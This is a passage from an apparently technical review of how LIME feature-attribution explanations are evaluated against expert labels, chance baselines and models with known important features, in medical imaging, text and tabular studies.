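### Brain tumours and neurosurgeons

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) compared 16 heatmap methods, including LIME, on a network that grades brain tumours from MRI scans. Each patient had four types of scan, and the dataset includes masks that mark the tumour. Jin and colleagues also asked six neurosurgeons (five residents and a fellow) how closely the heatmaps matched their clinical judgment.

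On average, 14% of LIME's positive weight fell inside the tumour, which placed it 14th of the 16 methods. The best method reached 43%. LIME ranked higher on IoU, tying with two other methods for sixth place. Its IoU was only 0.05, but no method scored above 0.08.

How far LIME's 14% exceeds chance depends on whether random weight is scattered over the whole scan or only the brain. Each scan has 240 × 240 × 155 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or about 8.9 million. Suppose the tumour fills 100,000 of them and the whole brain 1.4 million. About 1% of weight scattered randomly over the entire scan would fall inside the tumour, making LIME's result more than twelve times chance. If the weight were scattered over the brain alone, 7% would fall inside the tumour, so LIME would do only twice as well as chance. The brain is the fairer comparison, because much of the scan is empty space around the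 head, comparable to stopwords in text, that no neurosurgeon would mark.

Jin and colleagues did use a random baseline in a different test. They removed the highest-ranked parts of each scan step by step and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing parts in random order. LIME had the best score of all 16 methods, even though it was near the bottom for the share of its weight inside the tumour. Similarly, in ERASER it found influential words that people had not highlighted. The deletion test favours methods that work by deletion, as Pham and colleagues showed for text, and LIME did poorly on synthetic scans where Jin and colleagues knew which region mattered. Still, a heatmap on the tumour doesn't show that the model relies on it, as *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) also warns.

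The neurosurgeons rated LIME 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave their highest rating, 0.7, to another method, SmoothGrad, although its IoU with the tumour was only 0.02. Ratings and IoU were weakly correlated across the methods (0.26). This may be partly because the surgeons cared about which scan a heatmap highlighted as well as where. One reported spending 90% of the time on a single type of scan, whereas the tumour mask is the same for all four types.

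However, these ratings are weak evidence. They cover only two patients, one whom the model classified correctly and one whom it misclassified. The surgeons also hardly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

On the brain scans in *MRxaI*, LIME highlighted many separate areas. The tumour was usually among them, so LIME got a respectable overlap (Dice) score, similar to those of the other tools. But its explanations were still unhelpful, because a doctor would have to check every highlighted area.

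### Mammograms and radiologists

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan asked two radiologists to grade explanations of ten mammograms, half benign and half malignant. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and RISE, which hides random parts of an image and scores individual pixels instead of patches. For LIME, the radiologists saw the six most important patches. Grades ran from 0, for complete disagreement with the radiologist's opinion, to 3, for complete agreement.

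No explanation received a 3. These are the average grades, calculated from the published scores:

| Method | First radiologist | Second radiologist | Benign, both | Malignant, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| RISE | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| SHAP | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Rafferty and colleagues conclude that LIME did worst and RISE best. The first radiologist's grades support this, but the second graded LIME and RISE equally and SHAP highest. Rafferty and colleagues also see no difference between benign and malignant images, although LIME received seven points for the benign ones and one for the malignant ones. With ten images, that gap could be due to chance. It could also reflect the limit set by patch size, since the radiologists complained that the explanations covered only parts of a tumour along with many irrelevant areas.

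The radiologists graded explanations shown to them, but they graded no random patches for comparison. Grading usually risks overstating agreement, so LIME's average of 0.4 is a poor result even for this design. We can't tell from this score whether LIME did better than chance, because six random patches of breast tissue might also have averaged 0.4, or they might have received zero every time.

Rafferty and colleagues also compared the methods with one another on 56 mammograms, taking the same number of top pixels from each. Pairs of methods shared between 22% and 28% of these pixels on average, which they call startlingly low. Random selections would on average share a percentage equal to the share of the image that LIME's six patches cover, which they don't report. If the patches cover 10% of the image, the methods overlapped more than twice as much as random selections would. If they cover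 25%, the overlap is about what chance would produce. The overlap between methods doesn't measure their agreement with the radiologists.

All three methods sometimes highlighted the black background and tended to do so on the same mammograms, usually ones with an irregular breast shape. Rafferty and colleagues assume that the methods were at fault, because the model classified 96% of the test images correctly. But if three methods highlight the background of the same image, the model may have used something there. The mammograms came from two collections that look different, and if one contained more malignant cases than the other, recognising the collection would have helped the model classify the images.

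## Tests on models whose important features are known

When several methods highlight the black background of a mammogram, either the methods or the model could be at fault. Testing LIME on a model whose important features are already known removes this ambiguity. If a logistic regression uses only five words and LIME misses two of them, the error is LIME's, because its explanation is compared with the model rather than with an expert's opinion. The tests below measure faithfulness and involve no experts, but they indicate how much of a mismatch with experts LIME could cause on its own.

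### The recall test in the original paper

Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. Each model could use at most ten words from any one review. They used four methods to select up to ten words from each of 400 test reviews per dataset, and measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that the method selected.

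| Method | How it picks words | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | largest weights in the local surrogate, from 15,000 altered copies | above 90% for both models on both datasets |
| Parzen | steepest gradients of a smooth approximation to the model | low overall |
| Greedy | removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes | similar to Parzen on logistic regression, much worse on trees |
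| Random | any ten words | 17% for a review with 60 distinct words (calculated) |

The greedy method does poorly on decision trees because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

If 60 distinct words per review is typical, a recall of 90% becomes 0.88 after correcting for chance, which is far better than anything LIME achieved against human highlights. But the test is easier than the limit of ten words suggests. Maas (2020) reran the published code for a student internship report, *How do you explain that?*, and counted the words the models used. The logistic regression used two or three per review on average, and the tree 1.4 or 1.5, so LIME could pick ten words to find about two.

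LIME's list can therefore include many irrelevant words. If a model uses 2.5 words and LIME finds 90% of them, a full list of ten words has a precision of only 0.23. Most of the irrelevant words should have weights near zero, so a reader who looks at the weights might not be misled, but an overlap score that ignores weights would count these words in full.

Maas made the test harder by letting the logistic regression use more words, between 7 and 10 per review on average, and recall fell. SHAP found every word in the original logistic regression test, but LIME did better than SHAP on the trees. Maas did not test random selection. This is a single student project, so I wouldn't put much weight on its ranking of the methods, but the word counts are a useful check on the original result.

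The count for trees probably leaves out words that the tree checked for but the review did not contain. Maas's tree contained more than 200 different words, and it could hardly have classified most reviews after checking one or two of them. If the count does leave out absent words, the 90% covers only the words present in a review, although the absence of "boring" may have mattered just as much to the prediction.

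Sparse logistic regression is also close to the best case for LIME, because LIME's surrogate is a sparse linear model. The result shows that LIME can recover the features of a simple model, but it provides little evidence of how well LIME would do on BERT.

### A random score that reflects the scoring rule

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested more complicated models, including random forests and support vector machines. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user then had to decide from the explanation alone whether to trust the prediction. These are the ranges of F1 scores (here out of 100) for trustworthy predictions, across four models and two datasets:

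| Explanation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Parzen | 81.7 | 94.3 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 58.1 |
| Random | 14.2 | 14.8 |

Most of the large gap between LIME and random selection may come from a difference in the rules. With LIME or Parzen, the simulated user subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy words and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. With greedy or random lists, the user rejected the prediction if even one untrustworthy word appeared. Because a quarter of the words were untrustworthy, a list of ten random words would include none of them only $0.75^{10}=5.6\%$ of the time. A user with random lists would therefore reject about 94% of all predictions, whether or not they were trustworthy. Even if every prediction this user accepted were trustworthy, the F1 score would be only about 11, not far from the reported 14 or 15.

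Parzen is the fairer comparison because the user treated its explanations the same way as LIME's. LIME's advantage over Parzen is much smaller, at 2 to 13 points.

### Planting a feature the model has to use

Another approach is to add artificial features to the data and check whether explanations reveal them. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words that were informative in the training and validation data but useless in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests that were equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. A simulated user who treated the artificial words as untrustworthy picked the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with greedy ones. Parzen's explanations were only slightly better than random.

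However, planting a feature does not guarantee that the model uses it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built images and models in which some features were supposed to matter more than others, and found that some explanation methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that if the background and the foreground both predict the label, the model may use only the background. An explanation that gives the foreground no credit would then be right, but the benchmark would count it as wrong.

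Zhou and colleagues, who include Ribeiro, avoid this problem by making the original content useless:

1. They take photographs of two similar bird species and reassign the labels at random, so that the bird no longer says anything about the label.
2. They add an artefact to every photograph with a positive new label. It is a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise.
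3. They train a network on the altered photographs. A network that ignores the artefact can expect to be right half the time, so one with over 95% accuracy must be using it.

If researchers keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, a model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.

They trained 100 networks this way, 70 of which passed 95%, and explained those with LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods. The score is the share of an explanation's total weight that falls where the artefact could appear:

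$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

$F$ is the set of pixels in that region, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $s_i$ is the weight of pixel $i$. The ideal score is close to 100%. On average, a random explanation scores the percentage of the image that the region covers, and Zhou and colleagues draw this chance level on their charts.

No method came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image on average. After correcting for chance, that is 0.48, or about halfway from random to perfect. The paper shows LIME's scores only in a plot, but LIME's average must have been below SHAP's. Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights in a text model, on beer reviews that they did not use to test LIME, and called the result barely better than random. Only the words "a" and "the" predicted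 the label in these reviews, and those words received 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the text.

The score is harsher on LIME than an overlap score would be, because it counts the small weights as well as the large ones. Suppose the artefact covers 10% of a photograph, and LIME gives its patches a weight of 0.20 and every other patch a noisy weight of 0.02 in either direction. The artefact gets

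$$\frac{0.10\times 0.20}{0.10\times 0.20+0.90\times 0.02}=53\%$$

of the total, although the highest-ranked patches would all be correct. Patches are also a poor fit for some artefacts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the algorithm that cuts up the image may overlook a faint one.

### Features that matter by their absence

The networks in this experiment could classify a photograph as negative simply because it had no watermark. Explanations generally detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues point out that a method like LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't add one. On a photograph without a watermark, hiding patches barely changes the prediction, so LIME's weights are mostly noise.

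This limitation also affects comparisons with experts. A physician might rule out pneumonia because a scan shows no shadow on the lungs. If the model also relies on the absence of a shadow, LIME can't reveal this by removing a patch of the image, so its list of important features will differ from the physician's even though the physician and the model agree. The problem is smaller for tables, because LIME redraws values instead of deleting them and can change a symptom from absent to present.

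Zhou and colleagues also applied the explanation methods to the networks at several points during training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the weight should rise too. It rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for LIME and the other methods. Before using an explanation method on a real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which one trains a model that must use certain known features and checks that the method finds them.

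### Additive models

The recall test checks which features LIME finds, but not whether their weights are right. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested the weights on models that are sums of separate effects:

$$F(\mathbf{x})=C_1+C_2+\dots+C_m,\qquad C_j=f_j(\mathbf{x}_{D_j})$$

Each effect $f_j$ uses a subset of the features, $D_j$, and its contribution $C_j$ to a prediction is known exactly. If an effect combines two features, the test adds the contributions an explanation gives to each and compares the sum with $C_j$. For example, if $C_j$ is 0.3, an explanation that gives one feature 0.1 and the other 0.2 has no error on that effect.

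Carmichael and Scheirer measured error as the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions. Under the usual definition (one minus the cosine), a perfect explanation scores 0 and one with random signs scores 1 on average. They did not include a random baseline. For real data, they used generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and neural networks with the same additive structure.

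| Dataset | LIME, GAM | SHAP, GAM | LIME, network | SHAP, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (credit) | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | not tested | not tested | 0.253 | 0.049 |

LIME did reasonably well on the networks, coming second among the tested methods on all three tabular datasets. On the generalized additive model (GAM) for credit data, it was barely better than random signs. On 2,000 artificial models, the errors of all the methods grew as the number of features and interactions between features increased. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder models, which made it appear to improve with more features.

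LIME does much worse than SHAP in this test, partly because of how the test defines a contribution. When the effects of an additive model don't interact, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is its contribution minus the average contribution, $f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i]$. Carmichael and Scheirer use the true effects to add the average back before they compare, so SHAP's errors are close to zero almost by definition.

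The test converts LIME's coefficients less favourably, multiplying each by the feature's value, which can misrepresent a correct surrogate. Suppose a model's effect of age is $0.02\times(\text{age}-60)$ and LIME recovers the slope exactly. For a patient aged 60, the true contribution is 0, but the test records LIME's estimate as $0.02\times 60=1.2$. GAMs often centre their effects on zero in this way, which may explain some of LIME's large errors on them. An overlap score that ranked features by LIME's original weights would not be affected by the conversion.

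The paper also measures the correlation between how accurately a method predicts the model's output and how faithful its contributions are. This correlation ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven models, so a surrogate that fits well can still get the contributions wrong.

### Suppressor variables

Some features help a model without having any relationship of their own to the label. Statisticians call them suppressor variables because they let the model cancel out noise in another feature.

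Suppose a blood test for glucose reads too high in warm rooms, and the data include the room temperature. Let $s$ be the patient's true glucose level and $t$ the error caused by temperature, measured so that the temperature column equals $t$. The two columns are

$$x_1=s+t,\qquad x_2=t,$$

and the best model computes $x_1-x_2=s$. Temperature alone tells the model nothing about the patient. But if $s$ and $t$ vary independently and by the same amount, the blood test alone explains only half of the variation in true glucose, while the two columns together explain all of it.

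A linear model that predicts diabetes might subtract the day's temperature from every blood test reading. LIME would probably list both features, at least for a patient tested on an unusually warm day, because its default weights are proportional to a linear model's coefficients. A clinician asked which features matter for diabetes would mark only the blood test. LIME's two-item list would therefore have a precision of 50% against the clinician's choice, even though neither LIME nor the model has made a mistake.

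Whether a test should penalise LIME here depends on what "important" means. Temperature is important if the model only has to use it, but if an important feature must be associated with the disease, any explanation that lists temperature is wrong. Researchers who generate artificial data have to choose between these definitions. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, suggest that methods should not highlight features that are independent of the label, such as a white border added to random photographs. That rule is sensible for the border, which is unrelated to anything else in the picture, but wrong for temperature, which is also independent of the label yet helps the model predict from the blood test.

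Clinical data probably contain many features that cause weaker versions of this problem, such as the type of scanner or the time since a patient's last meal. Clinicians who know how a test works may well mark some of them as important. Others will look like mistakes in LIME's list, and an overlap score can't distinguish them from features that LIME included by accident.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

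In the test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, LIME tended to pick the features that separated the six regions over those that mattered within them. Each region had three active features out of eight, so three features picked at random would include 1.1 active ones on average. In the region where Zhang and colleagues later sampled more closely, none of the three features that separated the regions was active. If LIME picked those three there, its list would include no active features, which happens with only 18% of random lists.

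The separating features determine which rule the model applies, so they matter a great deal to anyone considering large changes to the input. LIME's default neighbourhood is wide enough to include such changes, so its list reflects what matters across a broad region around the input. A physician thinking about one patient may only want to know what matters at that patient's current values.

Narrowing the neighbourhood only partly solved the problem when Zhang and colleagues replaced the random forest with gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. LIME again picked out the local features, but its lists still included one of the separating features.

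These results also give us reason not to treat consistency as evidence of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on a model of criminal risk scores, and it selected the same five features each time, including race, age and the number of prior offences. They consider these explanations trustworthy because the features were the same across runs and for both defendants. But LIME could also be consistent if it repeatedly picked features that matter across the whole dataset and missed what mattered for one defendant. Nobody knew which features were important to that model, so we can't tell from this test whether that happened.

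### How instability lowers overlap

LIME's explanations can also vary between runs. In the breast-cancer example from *S-LIME*, only three features appeared consistently in the top five over 100 runs, and even the order of the top three varied. Each run used 1,000 altered copies and selected features with the Lasso. The LIME package uses 5,000 copies by default for tabular data, which reduces sampling error by a factor of about 2.2, so explanations would probably vary less with the default setting.

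A small calculation shows what this does to an overlap score. Suppose a table has 30 columns, and an expert marks exactly the five that matter most to the model. LIME always lists three of them, but $c$ columns with similar weights compete for the last two places, including the two correct ones. If each has the same chance, the expected number of shared features is

$$E[X]=3+2\cdot\frac{2}{c}=3+\frac{4}{c}$$

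| Columns competing for two places | Expected shared features | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no instability) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.64 |

With eight competing columns, LIME would find an average of 3.5 of the five features (70%) chosen by an expert who agrees perfectly with the model. A single run would find exactly three of them 54% of the time and all five 4% of the time. This is still far better than random selection, which would find 0.83 on average, but a reader could easily mistake the missing 30% for disagreement between the expert and the model.

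Instability can raise or lower LIME's agreement with experts. For any expert set $M$, the expected overlap is $\sum_{i\in M} q_i$, where $q_i$ is the share of runs in which LIME lists feature $i$. If the expert marked one of the competing columns that the model uses slightly less, an unstable LIME would sometimes list it by chance, whereas a stable one never would. Instability lowers agreement when the features it removes from the list are more likely to be the expert's than the features it adds.

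Averaging the overlap score over many runs gives a better estimate of the 70%, but does not raise it. To raise it, researchers need to steady the list itself, by averaging LIME's weights across runs before choosing the top five or by using more altered copies. *S-LIME* automates the second option. Each time a feature is about to join the list, the method tests whether its lead over the runner-up would survive a fresh sample. If the test gives a p-value $p_n$ above the chosen threshold $\alpha$, the method increases the number of copies from $n$ to about

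$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2$$

where $Z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. With 1,000 copies, a threshold of 0.05 and a p-value of 0.20, it would need about 3,800. If two features are equally important, no number of copies will separate them, so the method needs an upper limit.

Drawing more copies reduces only the sampling noise. In Zhang and colleagues' example, more copies from the same wide neighbourhood would probably make LIME pick the separating features more reliably, and could make it agree less with the locally active features.

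### Choosing columns for prediction

Some researchers use LIME to choose columns, train a new model on them, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on random columns, as in the study of temporal shifts mentioned earlier. If the model trained on LIME's columns is more accurate, that is only weak evidence that LIME picks the features experts consider important.

One reason is that random columns can be very easy to beat. If only five of 100 columns contain information about the outcome, five columns chosen at random will include none of them 77% of the time. LIME can beat random selection by finding one or two useful columns, whether or not an expert would have chosen them. In the glucose example, adding room temperature to the blood test doubles the share of variation explained, but a clinician would never mark room temperature as important. Experts can also mark a column that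 adds little to the model. A nephrologist might mark both creatinine and the filtration rate calculated from it, but the filtration rate would add almost nothing to a model that already has creatinine.

Retraining also produces a new model, which may use the columns differently from the model LIME was explaining. The deletion test on clinical notes avoided this problem by measuring how words influenced the model being explained. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that relies only on feature $x_1$. If a new model reaches the same accuracy using only $x_2$, a retraining test would make $x_1$ look unimportant, although the original model used nothing else.

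## Whether expert labels can serve as ground truth

A nephrologist who marks creatinine as important is making a claim about kidney disease, while LIME's weights describe how one model behaves. Expert labels can therefore serve as ground truth for LIME only if the model and the expert rely on the same features.

### A network that looks for the scanner mark

Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and the scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. A network trained on the hospital's X-rays to detect pneumonia relies on the mark and ignores the lungs. Painting over the mark lowers its predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.9 to 0.1, while painting over the lungs leaves it at 0.9.

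LIME divides one of these images into 40 patches. The scanner mark covers two of them, and a radiologist chooses two others that show a shadow on the lung. A faithful explanation lists the two patches with the mark, so it has no overlap with the radiologist's choices. Two random patches would have an expected precision of 0.05, so the faithful explanation scores worse than random selection. A program that finds lung shadows without ever running the network would get a perfect score.

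The hospital now crops the marks out of all its pictures and trains a second network, which relies on the shadow.

| What the network relies on | Faithful explanation | Program that ignores the network | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner mark | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Lung shadow | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The faithful method's score rises from 0 to 1, even though the method hasn't changed. Someone comparing the two methods by average overlap would pick the program that ignores the network.

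Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, trace this problem to the inputs of such scores. An overlap score compares an explanation with labels that stay the same whichever model is being tested, so the model affects the score only through the explanation. They call the missing property "model relativism". They find the problem especially common with images, where researchers often count an explanation as good if it picks out the right region, whether or not the model used that region.

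### The case against plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Human labels don't help either, because they reflect what the model should do, and we need to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

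The first argument holds for the models that people need LIME for. The exception is models that researchers built to use certain features, because they can check the explanations against those features.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, call this problem the "pitfall of plausibility" and illustrate it with a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. The exact contribution of each pixel is its weight times its value. These contributions scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the top-ranked pixel falls inside a box around the object. Wang and Wang then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that it had the largest contribution for every digit. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

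This example is weaker than it looks because the change adds the same amount to every digit's score, so the corner pixel doesn't affect which digit the model chooses. Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way would also cancel out the change, and LIME would then give the corner a weight of about zero. The scanner mark is a better example because it decides the prediction.

Researchers often judge explanations by how sensible they look. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. It also points out that when an explanation looks odd, we can't tell by looking whether the model or the method is at fault. *Unifying VXAI* adds that a sensible-looking explanation is also ambiguous,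 because the model and the method may both be wrong.

There is also an ethical objection. People who ask for an explanation want to understand a decision, while a method designed for plausibility is meant to convince them that the decision is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats this as a conflict of interest between the system and its users, and therefore as an ethical issue. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, propose working on understandability and usefulness, including whether a person and a model perform better together than either does alone.

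### Models that demonstrably use the expert's features

Overlap does measure faithfulness for the hospital's second network, because that network relies on the shadow that the radiologist marked. But the radiologist's mark shows only where the shadow is, so we need evidence that the network relies on it before we can interpret the score this way.

High accuracy is not enough evidence that a model uses the features experts consider important. Wang and Wang changed ImageNet photographs, too slightly for people to see, in ways that pushed an untrained network towards the right answer. The network then classified 99.96% of the altered photographs correctly, while a trained network of the same design classified 72.23% of the originals correctly. This case is artificial, since they needed the correct labels to make the changes. But a mark left on images by one hospital's scanner could have a similar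 effect in ordinary data, as long as the test images came from the same hospital.

Covering the shadow and checking whether the prediction changes is better evidence of what the network relies on, though it has to be done for each picture. In Han and Kim's heart study, for example, covering the ventricle or the highlighted area often made no real difference to the prediction. Suppose a network relies on the shadow in 40% of pictures and on something outside the radiologist's marks in the rest. Perfectly faithful explanations would have an average overlap of 0.40 with those marks. A LIME score of 0.35 would look poor but could be close to the best a faithful method can achieve, and a score of 0.60 would prove that some of LIME's explanations were wrong.

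### A mismatch as a warning about the model

A mismatch between explanations and expert labels could also be useful. Wang and Wang say that explanations should reveal where a model departs from prior knowledge, so that people can debug it. The SancScreen researchers suggested the same use for the feature that their specialists called irrelevant.

The more often LIME's list differs from the expert's by mistake, the weaker a mismatch is as evidence that a network relies on something it shouldn't. Suppose 10% of networks do, and LIME's list differs from the expert's for 90% of those.

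| Sound networks whose lists also clash | Chance that a network with a clash is faulty |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 14% |

We can't get the figure in the first column from expert labels, because we need a separate test to know which networks are sound. Some disagreements between LIME and the expert labels will also come from sound networks that LIME explains correctly, such as those that use suppressor variables.

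Even a 25% chance of a fault is a good reason to investigate, since painting over a scanner mark takes minutes. Overlap with the expert labels is therefore useful for finding suspicious models. It is not a good way to grade LIME, because the most useful explanation LIME could give of the first network has an overlap of zero.

### Reading explanations as facts about the data

Some researchers make the reverse mistake and treat an explanation of a model as a finding about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. A typical paper might conclude from a feature's large weight that the feature drives customer satisfaction, which holds only if the explanation describes the model correctly and the model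 is also right about the customers.

Ragodos and colleagues tested the inference on simulated data in which the outcome followed a simple linear rule. They compared the signs, ranking and top features of SHAP and LIME explanations with the true effects. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. The researchers had turned off LIME's binning to improve its explanations, so the results don't carry over exactly to the default settings.

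An expert who knew the true effects perfectly would therefore have disagreed with LIME in many of these simulations, even though no scanner mark was involved. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and testing those separately. They also found that averaging explanations over several accurate models brought the explanations closer to the true effects. Averaging probably removes quirks of the individual models, which helps someone studying customers but not someone checking one model, who needs to see those quirks.

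### How reliable the labels are

Even if a model reasons like a clinician, how well its explanations match expert labels depends on which clinician provides the labels. Some pairs of physicians in the pneumonia study hardly agreed with each other, and the same was true of the neurosurgeons who rated heatmaps. Both groups were grading explanations, so their agreement could be higher or lower when marking features themselves.

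Expert labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. On the trial reports in ERASER, people told to mark everything relevant highlighted about three times as much text as the original annotators. Even if the longer highlights contain all of the shorter ones, their precision against the shorter ones is only 0.31. An explanation could therefore find all the relevant evidence and still get a low score because the original annotators stopped early.

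The annotators' backgrounds may also affect which features they mark. *Unifying VXAI* cites research in which people's ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and with their culture. This is only indirect evidence, because the research concerns ratings and not which features people would mark.

Another question is whether the marked features are enough to make the prediction. For text, one can give the model only the marked words $r$ and measure how much its probability for the predicted class $j$ falls:

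$$\text{sufficiency gap}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Jacovi and Goldberg list sufficiency among the existing tests of explanations, and it works equally well on an expert's marks. If a model gives a probability of 0.90 for a full patient note and 0.55 for only the words a clinician marked, the gap is 0.35. The prediction may depend on words the clinician didn't mark, but the probability may also have dropped because a note with most of its words missing is unusual input.

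For tabular data, retraining a model on only the expert's columns avoids that problem. Suppose the best model built from the expert's six columns is 75% accurate, while the model being explained uses all twenty and is 85% accurate. The larger model is then very likely using something outside the expert's list, and a faithful explanation should include it. Equal accuracy would not prove that the larger model relies only on the expert's columns, since it might reach the same accuracy through others.

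### Agreement between experts as a reference point

If two clinicians each choose six columns and agree on only four, it makes little sense to expect LIME to match either of them on all six. The clinicians' level of agreement is a more realistic target, provided that both worked independently from the same instructions.

Let $p_i$ be the share of clinicians who mark column $i$. If two clinicians mark columns independently, they both mark $\sum_i p_i^2$ of the same columns on average. A fixed list $L$ contains, on average, $\sum_{i\in L}p_i$ of the columns a clinician marks. Suppose a table has twenty columns, and each clinician has an 80% chance of marking each of six columns, a 20% chance of marking each of another six, and no chance of marking the other eight. A clinician then marks six columns on average.

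| List compared with one clinician's | Average number of shared columns |
|---|---|
| Six random columns | 1.8 |
| Another clinician's columns | 4.1 |
| The six most popular columns | 4.8 |

Agreement between experts is a reference point, but the last row shows that a score can exceed it. A list of the columns clinicians choose most often leaves out each clinician's personal choices, so it can agree with clinicians better than they agree with one another. A LIME score above a second expert's therefore doesn't mean that LIME's explanations reflect the disease better than the experts' choices do.

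One way to place LIME on this scale is

$$R=\frac{\text{LIME}-\text{random}}{\text{second expert}-\text{random}}$$

If LIME shares 3.0 columns with the clinicians on average, $R$ is 0.53, or about halfway from random selection to a second clinician. $R$ becomes useless when experts barely agree. If two clinicians shared only 2.0 columns, a LIME list that shared 2.5 would have an $R$ of 3.5, mostly because the denominator is so small. Studies should report all three counts as well as the ratio.

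### Explanations that users can check

Many users don't care how a model works internally and want reasons they can compare with what they know. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues this and reports that users never asked to understand the mechanics of an algorithm. But it treats plausibility as only one of several criteria, and it quotes an expert who warns that a false explanation could be especially deadly in medicine.

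Clinicians seem to value plausibility. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care. The clinicians wanted explanations that were clear, plausible and actionable, particularly in complex or unfamiliar situations. In one scenario, two methods explained the same correct alert. One method's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. Such disagreements did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alerts were accurate.

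Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinical workers, mostly nurses, about explanations for a model that predicts in-hospital deaths from admission notes. Fifteen preferred written reasons and twelve preferred LIME. Fourteen said the words LIME highlighted matched their own thinking, while 21 complained about irrelevant words in highlights taken from the model's attention weights.

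Those fourteen responses are encouraging for LIME, but Hou and Wang had already removed obviously wrong or irrelevant output from the examples, and the survey included no random highlights. The favourite method also shows the risk of relying on preferences. GPT-4 wrote the reasons after seeing the note and the outcome it had to explain, but without access to the prediction model's workings, so its reasons could be medically excellent and still be unrelated to why the model made its prediction.

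Testing whether explanations help people make decisions is stricter, but it doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer.

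### Fraud analysts and random explanations

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) is a rare study that combined LIME, real experts and random explanations. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases, 500 under each condition, and could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. In the explanation conditions, they saw six features, each coloured green or red to show the direction of its effect. Some lists contained random features, and others contained features that could not matter, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

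| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost through wrong decisions | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and model's score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
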